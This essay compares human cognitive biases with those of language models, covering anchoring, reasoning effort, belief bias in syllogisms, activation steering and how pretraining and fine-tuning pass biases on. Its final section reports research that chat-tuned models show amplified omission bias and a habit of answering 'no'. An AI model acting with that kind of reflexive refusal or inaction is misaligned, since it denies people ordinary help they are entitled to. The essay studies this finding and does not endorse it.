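| 1 | 70.0% | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.634 | 0.781 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.587 | 0.832 |
| 31 | 99.0% | −0.560 | 0.959 |

If the penalty for each sample is 0.05, the mind does best to draw one sample and accept being wrong 30% of the time. If the penalty is 0.001, it does best to draw 31 samples, and the error rate falls to about 1%. The samples come from the same memories and concepts in both cases, and only the penalty differs.

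This works because each sample is independent and more likely to be right than wrong. If each had a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, and adding more samples would lower that further.

Levy (2023) criticises resource rationality in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*. He thinks it is a mistake to infer that people are rational from the fact that their minds approximate Bayesian inference. A poor approximation can be far from the ideal. Also, almost any behaviour maximises the theory's formula for some choice of penalties on time and computing power. To test the theory, researchers have to measure or set these penalties independently, then check whether people respond to them.

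### Anchoring as stopping early

Anchoring is a human bias that seems to vary with incentives. It is the tendency of estimates to stay close to a starting number, even an irrelevant one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed participants a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

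Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues proposed in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (2018) that people start from the anchor, adjust step by step towards what they know, and stop when adjusting further isn't worth the time. Each step improves the estimate by less than the one before, so it makes sense to stop before reaching the best answer.

A simplified example shows how this produces a bias. Suppose someone would estimate 40 if they fully used their knowledge. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, but takes enough effort that it is worthwhile only if it brings the estimate more than 2 points closer. Starting from 10, the first step gains 7.5 points and the fifth gains 2.4. A sixth would gain only 1.8, so the person stops after five steps, at about 33. Starting from 65, they stop by the same rule after four steps, at about 48. The two estimates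 are 15 points apart, although the person knows the same things in both cases.

If each step took a tenth as much time, the person would continue to about 39 from the low anchor and 41 from the high one, and the difference would shrink to about 1.5 points. In the model that Lieder and colleagues used, the individual steps are random, but the average error shrinks in much the same way. More steps would help here, but voting wouldn't, because everyone who started from 10 would stop too low.

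Lieder and colleagues tested the idea in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018) by varying the penalties for time and error separately. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was high and more when the penalty for error was high. This suggests that at least part of the bias is a way of saving time. A competing explanation is that the anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it. A low number, for example, might make someone think of reasons the true figure could be low. If so, part of anchoring comes from association, and extra time might not remove it, because people could spend that time recalling more of the same one-sided facts.

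### What limits may have done for human intelligence

According to Griffiths, three limits have shaped human intelligence: the short time people have to learn, limited computing power, and limited communication.

Limited computing power encourages people to break problems into parts. Mathematicians have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's cube, but the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using subgoals such as completing one side first and a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences. A machine with enough computing power could plan all the way to the end without subgoals. Griffiths notes that Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't tell what the moves were meant to achieve.

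People also can't copy their knowledge into another person's brain. Griffiths thinks this is why they need teaching, language and institutions that pass knowledge on. A machine can transfer what it has learned directly to another machine, so he expects AI systems without this limit to lack some of these human features. He makes an exception for machines that work under conditions like ours, such as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

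Language models only partly fit these predictions. They can be copied as Griffiths describes, yet they explain, teach and break problems into subgoals. They learned to do this partly from human text, and partly because they can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a long problem takes them several steps. A limit can therefore explain why a trait arose in people even if another mind could have the trait without that limit.

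Traits that come from human limits don't have to cause errors. The human method for solving the Rubik's cube takes more than twice as many moves as necessary, but it still solves the cube. A machine could use the same subgoals, which people would find easy to follow, and solve the cube in a fraction of a second.

### Ten bits per second

Slowness has two components:

time to answer = number of successive steps × time per step

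The number of steps depends on the problem and the method, while the time per step depends mostly on the hardware. People seem to need many steps and to take a long time over each one.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. They start with a skilled typist, who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters per word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

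The rate is similar when people hardly have to move. In a memory contest called Speed Cards, competitors study a shuffled pack and later recall its order. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶, so the order carries about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, which works out to about 18 bits per second. Rates for other activities range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

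| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. In typing, it counts which key is pressed but not how hard, because only the choice of key changes the text. The brain handles far more information internally. Zheng and Meister put the input from the senses at about a billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10.

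Zheng and Meister don't think noisy or unreliable neurons can explain the gap, since individual neurons are remarkably precise. A larger part of the explanation is that people pursue only one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. But the brain seems to have enough neurons to pursue many lines of thought at once, and Zheng and Meister have seen no convincing account of what stops it.

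One possibility they discuss is that people think about one thing at a time because of how brains evolved. The earliest brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human thought may have inherited that design. If so, the limit is an accident of evolution, and engineers have no reason to copy it. If it instead comes from interference between shared representations, as Frankland and colleagues propose, a machine with similar representations may also have to think about one thing at a time.

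Even then, an artificial mind could take each turn much faster than a person. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, produces roughly 400 bits per second by the measure Zheng and Meister use for typists. They also note that AI programs in StarCraft tournaments have to be slowed down so that they take no more actions than a person could.

### A brain run a thousand times faster

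If Turing was right about what computers can mimic, an emulation of a person's brain, detailed enough to think exactly as the person does, would keep the person's concepts even if it ran a thousand times faster. Nobody has built such an emulation, and some philosophers doubt that it would have a mind at all. At a thousand times the speed, it would think at 10,000 bits per second instead of 10, and would do 1,000 hours of thinking, or nearly six weeks' worth, in one hour.

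It even passes French's reaction-time test if the interrogator multiplies all the times by 1,000, because seeing "bread" still speeds up its recognition of "butter" by the same proportion.

The emulation also keeps every bias. If the person would have adjusted an estimate from 10 to 33 and stopped, the emulation does the same, only sooner. It feels it has thought for long enough after the same number of steps, because that feeling depends on what happens inside it. It forgets as many items during a calculation as the person would, and the week's news sways it as easily.

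Speed could still help the emulation indirectly. In the second a person would need to draw one sample, it could draw a thousand. Drawing just 31 could reduce its error rate from 30% to 1% in the earlier example. But it would have to decide to do this, and would find the extra samples as tedious as the person would. Engineers could instead run 31 copies and let them vote, although identical copies would share the same mistaken beliefs and the same tendency to stop early.

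### Do models and people find the same problems slow?

Thinking is harder to separate from the number of steps it takes than from the time each step takes. Researchers can count the steps that reasoning models write, which lets them compare artificial minds with human ones. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues asked whether these models write the most on the problems that take people longest.

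The published study used seven kinds of problem, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another. The researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, since processing time depends more on the computer than on the effort a problem requires, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Their comparison therefore covers the number of steps but not the time each one takes.

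The main model was DeepSeek-R1. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that the number of tokens it wrote had an average correlation of 0.57 with human response times within each kind of problem. Across the kinds, the correlation was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven data points. Arithmetic took both people and models the least effort, and the coloured grids took the most. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern in five other models, and extends the finding to problems that involve working out the best explanation.

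The match has also appeared in a practical task, content moderation. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that three leading models wrote more when judging posts that took people longer to judge. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested people and models on invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the words that took people longer, but the results across models didn't support a general match.

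### Why the match might arise

Some of the match must come from the problems themselves. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any method, so any system that writes out its working will tend to write more. Hard problems would then require extra steps whatever concepts the solver has.

Hu and Wang looked for a closer resemblance between models and people in arithmetic. They gave two open models from OpenAI, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, problems that varied in ways known to affect people: addition or subtraction, carrying or no carrying, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

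More surprisingly, carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits, but not when they were in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, but the smaller one didn't. The sum requires a carry in either format, so mathematical difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. The evidence for a difference is fairly weak, however, because an effect that is statistically significant in only one format may still be about the same size in both.

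Critics doubt that a correlation can show that models reason as people do. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) argues that de Varda and colleagues assumed a causal link they hadn't demonstrated. The researchers varied how much effort GPT-OSS-120B was supposed to make, and its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. Other critics point out that a model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produces its answer, and that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in behaviour and did not claim that the underlying algorithms were the same.

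Hu and Wang found that the match with human response times was just as good at low, medium and high effort. This was a weak test, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, especially in arithmetic. Hu and Wang suspect that models learn during training how much to write for each kind of problem. They also describe earlier work in which researchers trained smaller models to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. So a model can learn to produce long reasoning without learning which problems need it.

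### Knowing when to give up

A mind also has to decide when to stop working on a problem, and people and models do this differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues, along with the human studies behind them. On the coloured grids, the models again tended to write more about the puzzles that took people longer, though the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

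Wang then compared people's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle and found that the successful ones took about 27% longer. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. This suggests that some people gave up early when they saw little chance of success.

Averaged over all the puzzles, the models' failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones. This is partly because harder puzzles produce both long attempts and wrong answers, but the models still differed from people when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. The models' failed attempts also contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful attempts of similar length.

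Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. A third task, on relations between things, gave a less clear pattern. Still, the result suggests that a machine can take more steps on roughly the same problems as people do, without sharing their tendency to give up.

The models aren't obviously better at managing their effort, either. *When to Think and When to Look* (2025) found that switching on reasoning in smaller vision-language models roughly doubled the typical number of tokens on easy questions, where reasoning helped least. A resource-rational system would save its effort for questions where more thinking helps.

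### Buying more steps

Companies now sell reasoning models with a setting for how much the model thinks, as *Exstill* (2026) describes. OpenAI, for instance, offers effort levels from none to max and charges for the reasoning tokens. The user or application developer can therefore pay for more reasoning, whereas a person's brain and circumstances limit how much that person can think.

Additional reasoning has diminishing returns, as in the sampling example. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort often improved accuracy only slightly, even though reasoning already accounted for about 95% of the cost of generating text in a typical run. Even a step that takes very little time or computing power can be a waste if it rarely changes the answer.

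A model can take more steps without a longer wait if some of them happen at the same time. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with several short attempts in parallel on two sets of theorem-proving problems. A program could check each proof, so a single correct attempt was enough. The short attempts solved slightly more problems, 36.4% versus 34.8% on one set and 6.9% versus 5.5% on the other. They took about a sixth or a seventh of the time and used about a quarter of the tokens.

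This avoids the single line of thought that keeps people slow, but it depends on a reliable checker. Without one, the system has to choose among the attempts some other way, such as by a vote, which doesn't remove mistakes the attempts share. Longer reasoning may reduce some of these mistakes. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that longer reasoning made the strongest models less susceptible to nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. For GPT-5, though, it cost roughly 30 to 100 times as much as reasoning at minimal effort.

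## When knowledge of the subject sways logic

Extra time can reduce errors that come from stopping too early. It may help less with errors that come from knowing about the subject. Consider this argument:

All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. All insects need oxygen and so do mice, but it doesn't follow that mice are insects. People see this flaw more easily when they already know the conclusion is false, as they do here. Many accept an argument of the same form when its conclusion is believable.

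People judge an argument's logic differently depending on what it is about and whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, and they also call it belief bias when the believability of the conclusion is the cause. This bias may come more directly from having concepts than any other human bias, since someone who knew nothing about roses or mice would have no beliefs about them to be misled by.

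### Roses, whales and four cards

Both arguments are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each combination of validity and believability.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers; robins are birds; so robins have feathers | All mammals walk; whales are mammals; so whales walk |
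| Invalid | All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers | All insects need oxygen; mice need oxygen; so mice are insects |

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) review evidence from human studies in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and others, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. They also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

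Content can help as well as mislead, as Peter Wason's selection task shows. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule to test is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. You have to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose the D, but far more choose the 3 than the 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

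In another version, the cards stand for people in a bar and show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older. Many more people get this version right by checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. In one study, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time.

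### Content effects in early language models

Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of three tasks to people and to five language models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then..." with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models both did well, and content had no detectable effect on their accuracy. But the models were less confident when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge.

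Content clearly affected how accurately people and all five models judged syllogisms. Both people and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

The Wason task was the hardest. Most people did no better than chance, even with familiar rules. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the familiar rules but not on the abstract ones. The models generally did better than people, and familiar rules helped them too, though for two of the five the evidence was only marginal. Even where the models shared this human bias, they made different mistakes. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, like the D and the 3. The models did this less often, but they more often chose a card like the F, which isn't named in the rule.

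The larger models in this study were generally more accurate, but they didn't always show smaller content effects. A reader of those results alone could reasonably have expected the bias to persist as models improved.

### Newer models

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms of all 64 classical types. They measured the content effect as

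content effect = ½ × [(*A*_VB − *A*_VU) + (*A*_IU − *A*_IB)]

where *A* is accuracy, V and I stand for valid and invalid arguments, and B and U for believable and unbelievable conclusions. A score of 0 means that belief makes no difference, and a score of 1 means that it decides every answer.

When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B answered immediately, it correctly judged 97.3% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 60.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, it was right 97.1% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable and 90.8% when it was believable. The content effect, which is the average of these two accuracy gaps, was 0.213. When the model reasoned step by step first, the effect fell below 0.02 and overall accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%.

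Even before that improvement, the model's bias differed somewhat from the human one. People mainly accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe, whereas this model mainly rejected good arguments for false conclusions.

Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms, half of which used nonsense words, as in "All blargs are zimons". They measured the difference in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict. The difference was less than 2 percentage points for the four best models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B. The average was about 11 points, and one model trained to reason at length, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, had a difference of 28 points.

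That last figure is misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, and their totals imply that 58 of the 78 syllogisms in the conflict group were valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 in the other group. A model that answered "invalid" every time would score 26% on the first group and 78% on the second, so it would look heavily biased even though it ignored the arguments. Qwen3-Next Thinking recognised only 43% of the valid arguments and hardly ever accepted an invalid one. Doing this regardless of content would produce a difference of about 30 points, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" can explain the whole result. The problem hardly affects the four best models, which were nearly perfect on both groups.

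Poddar and colleagues asked models about validity, then scored the same answers again as if the question had been about believability. The best models scored only about 52% on believability, and the researchers also suggest that these models judge logic well but struggle to judge what is plausible. But a perfect logician who knew everything about the world would have scored 51%, so the result doesn't show that these models gained logic at the expense of knowledge.

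Success with syllogisms doesn't guarantee success with other kinds of reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new evidence weakens it. It reports confirmation bias, a tendency to stick with what one already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. GPT-5-mini correctly identified evidence as weakening its conclusion 95% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20% of the time. GPT-5.1 also showed the bias, but extended reasoning suppressed it in Qwen3-32B. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) warn that cognitive biases reduced in one context often return in another.

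### A Bayesian illustration

A simple calculation illustrates how a mind could keep its knowledge while losing almost all of the bias, though nobody has shown that people or language models reason this way.

Suppose a reasoner has an imperfect way of checking arguments and also treats believability as a clue. Before checking, it gives an argument a probability *p* of being valid, where *p* is 0.7 if the conclusion is believable and 0.3 if it isn't. The check is right with probability *a*, and it reports "invalid". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is valid after all is

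*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

With a believable conclusion and a check that is right 80% of the time, this is 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37.

| How often the check is right | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.004 |

If the check is right only 60% of the time, the reasoner overrules it and accepts the argument whenever the conclusion is believable. At 80%, it rejects the argument whether or not the conclusion is believable, but is less sure when it is. This resembles the easiest task in Lampinen and colleagues' study, where content affected the models' confidence but not their accuracy. At 99%, belief has almost no influence. The reasoner has the same knowledge of roses at all three levels and gives it the same initial weight.

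### Content and logic inside a model

Qwen3-14B's improvement with step-by-step reasoning fits this explanation, but its answers alone can't show whether belief and logic became more separate inside the model. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for evidence in the model's internal activity. They averaged the activity just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average for "invalid". The result is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in the model's internal space. They calculated a second vector in the same way from the model's judgements of whether single statements were true.

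In the two models studied most closely, the similarity between the validity and truth vectors was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means they point the same way and about 0 means they are unrelated. Vectors for two unrelated judgements, such as whether a request was harmful, were much less similar to the validity vector. Adding the truth vector to a model's activity while it judged an argument could reverse its verdict. These models therefore represent "this follows" and "this is true" in overlapping ways, which makes the two easy to confuse.

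Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the content effect across the ten models but did not significantly change the similarity of the two vectors. As in the illustration, the link between belief and validity seems to remain but to influence the answer less. Models whose vectors were more similar still tended to have larger content effects, whether or not they reasoned first.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias without having the model write out its reasoning. They took a model's average activity when judging arguments and subtracted its average activity when judging single statements. Adding 1.5 times this difference to Qwen2.5-32B's activity lowered its content effect from 0.348 to 0.072, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

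Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried a similar technique on eight smaller models in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They compared a model's activity when it judged arguments correctly with its activity when content misled it, then added a multiple of the difference to its activity as it judged new arguments. They tried a range of multiples and reported the best.

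| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Adaptive | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

These content effects aren't directly comparable with Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures. Half of the measure is the difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, which partly reflects a general preference for one answer.

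Fixed steering didn't help Llama 3.2 3B. Pushing its activity one way improved its accuracy on valid arguments, and the opposite push improved it on invalid ones. The adaptive method sets the direction for each argument by comparing the model's activity with stored examples of valid and invalid arguments. Its success suggests that the model's activity contained more information about validity than its answers reflected. But the method comes close to working out the answer separately and then pushing the model towards it, so its success is weak evidence that the model itself reasons better.

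Valentino and colleagues also checked three of the models for side effects. Steering made them slightly worse at predicting ordinary English text. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rose by 2% for Llama 3.2 1B, 4% for Qwen and 9% for Gemma. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Llama and Qwen improved by a few points, but Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.2%.

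Another test, Rulebreakers, measures whether a model detects when a formally correct inference clashes with the facts. Qwen's score stayed at 88.2%, while Gemma's fell from 92.0% to 85.6%, so Gemma may have lost some of its ability to use knowledge when it should. None of these tests measures factual knowledge directly, but Qwen's results suggest that a model can become less biased with little loss of other abilities.

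### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to separating content from logic. Entrants built systems to judge syllogisms in English and 11 other languages. One example had the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. Its conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but doesn't follow from those premises.

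Some teams removed the subject matter from each syllogism before checking its logic. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used pattern matching and a language model to extract the syllogism's form, then looked it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Their system got a perfect score on the main English task. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also describes reducing syllogisms to their structure, which lowered content effects without extensive retraining.

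In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had a small model translate each sentence into logical notation and a theorem prover decide whether the conclusion followed. In their own tests on English syllogisms, the model alone was 84.2% accurate, with a content effect of 14.7 points. Adding the prover raised accuracy to 95.8% and cut the content effect to 2.3 points. When the model judged the translated formulas itself, accuracy was 79.2% and the content effect was 20.2 points, both worse than without the translation. The formulas still contained names such as "computer", so they showed what the argument was about.

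The prover doesn't alter the model, so the model's general knowledge is unaffected. But the system now depends on the model's translation. In one error, the model translated "not a computer" as a new category, "noncomputer", so the prover treated "computer" and "noncomputer" as unrelated.

Kartáč and colleagues also found that the competition's results are hard to interpret. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, or about 48 for each combination of validity and believability. By their calculation, a system that was 98% accurate and completely unbiased would still show an average content effect of about 2.3 points by chance. Only four entries in the main English task had a content effect too large for chance to explain. The ranking nevertheless penalised small effects heavily:

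score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

The unbiased system would score 98 / (1 + ln 3.3), or about 45 out of 100. For the same reason, the score of 27.8 that *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports for small models without a solver is a poor measure of their accuracy, since a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 8 points would score about the same.

### Is belief a good guide outside logic tests?

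In everyday life, people usually want to know whether to believe an argument's conclusion, and they rarely need to know whether the argument is valid. For example, someone who calls the argument that whales walk invalid has made a logical error but correctly believes that whales don't walk.

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that content effects may exist because they are useful. They may help people draw accurate conclusions about familiar situations, and help language models predict text, most of which describes believable things. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that most valid arguments in the training text have true premises, so models are trained on few valid arguments with false conclusions.

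Belief bias can be a sensible shortcut for a mind that checks logic badly, but it offers almost nothing to one that checks logic well. Suppose 70% of the arguments a reasoner meets for believable conclusions are valid, and 30% of those for unbelievable ones. Accepting every believable conclusion and rejecting every unbelievable one would then be right 70% of the time, which is better than a logic check that is right 60% of the time. In an experiment where half the arguments of each kind are valid, going by belief alone would be right only half the time.

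The shortcut also causes problems when people use arguments to test what they already think. If a doctor who believes a drug works accepts a weak argument for it because the conclusion seems right, and then becomes more confident because of the argument, the doctor has counted the same belief twice.

A careful reasoner can avoid this without ignoring what they know. They can accept that the argument about whales is valid, remember that whales don't walk, and conclude that one of the premises must be false. Logic alone can't reveal that some mammals don't walk, but knowing this doesn't make the argument invalid.

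## Biases learned from human text and human feedback

Any mind that treats a believable conclusion as a sign of a valid argument could develop belief bias, even if it had never encountered a person. Other human biases are harder to explain that way. When a language model's estimate drifts towards an irrelevant number, or its choice changes with the wording of a question, the model may simply have copied the bias from people, which would tell us little about whether human concepts cause human errors.

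Song and colleagues trace the cognitive biases of language models to the text the models learn from, the people who rate their answers, and their architecture. If a bias comes from the architecture, it should appear even in an untrained network.

### How text and raters could pass on a bias

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. For each word, it receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that word. Suppose 70% of the people who write about a puzzle give the same wrong answer, and the rest give the right one. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.88 bits. A model that has solved the puzzle, and gives the wrong answer a probability of only 0.1, averages 2.37 bits. Pretraining therefore favours the model that makes the mistake as often as people do.

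Human text also contains corrections of these biases. Textbooks and magazine articles explain the mistake most people make on the famous reasoning puzzles, so a model can learn the right answers to those. Biases in everyday cases are harder to remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that balancing a dataset can reduce a social stereotype, but cognitive biases pervade language, and someone has to decide what the corrected version should be.

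After pretraining, companies train the model further to be a useful assistant, which is called fine-tuning. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters who share a bias will tend to prefer answers that reflect it. Their feedback could also give the model a bias they don't have themselves. For example, if they slightly prefer cautious advice, training the model towards that preference may make it more cautious than any of them.

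### A bias before any training

Most language models use a causal mask, so each token's representation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In an untrained network, each layer roughly replaces a token's representation with an equal average of itself and all earlier ones. If the average were exactly equal, the last token in a three-token text would depend equally on all three after one layer. After two layers, it would depend 61% on the first token, 28% on the second and 11% on itself, because the second and third tokens would already contain part of the first.

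Real networks also have residual connections, which carry each token's own representation forward alongside the average. If the two have equal weight, the shares after two layers become 32%, 24% and 44%, so the beginning and the end now matter more than the middle.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived this U-shape for longer texts and deeper networks, then measured it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. The shape persisted after training. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by a different method in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Trained models tend to find information more reliably at the start or end of a long text than in the middle, and people remember the first and last items of a list best.

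The untrained network had read no human text and had no concepts, so a pattern that looks human can come from the architecture alone. It is less certain that the architecture fully explains the behaviour of trained models. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token influences the output and doesn't claim that this directly measures retrieval. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) adds that causal masks and residual connections produce the effect only under further conditions.

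The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B picked the first option in 77% to 79% of multiple-choice opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. They attribute this kind of bias to later training, but they tested finished models, so their results can't rule out the architecture as a cause.

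### Swapping the training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. It used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different collections of instructions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on both collections and ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples.

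They then measured 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which puts the model in the role of a manager making decisions. Each test has a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias. In the neutral version of the anchoring test, for example, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate. In the other version, it is first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, which is positive when the model's answer shifts in the direction expected of people.

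Models with the same instructions should have similar sets of 32 scores if biases come from the instructions, and models with the same pretraining should if biases come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues used a silhouette score to measure how well each grouping fitted. The score is 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028, and random grouping 0.014. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

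So pretraining mattered more, although even 0.104 means the groups overlapped a good deal. "Pretraining" here covers everything fixed before fine-tuning, and OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training data. The experiment also provides little evidence about raters, because the fine-tuning used example answers rather than people's preferences between answers.

It is even weaker evidence that models copy human errors. After the original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, but OLMo scored −0.32, and most cross-trained versions kept the direction of their pretrained model's bias. If both models had absorbed this bias from human writing, it should have had the same direction in each.

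### Chat training and the habit of saying no

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with several hundred people. The models had a stronger omission bias (a preference for doing nothing over acting) than people did in moral dilemmas.

Most of the models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. For example, if your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call, it is contradictory to say "no" both to leaving the call to help and to staying on it. In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, people's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points when the question was reversed, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The four models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

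Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version that was only pretrained had neither, and neither did Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. In this comparison, training on what people did in experiments left the model less biased than training on what people want a chatbot to be like.

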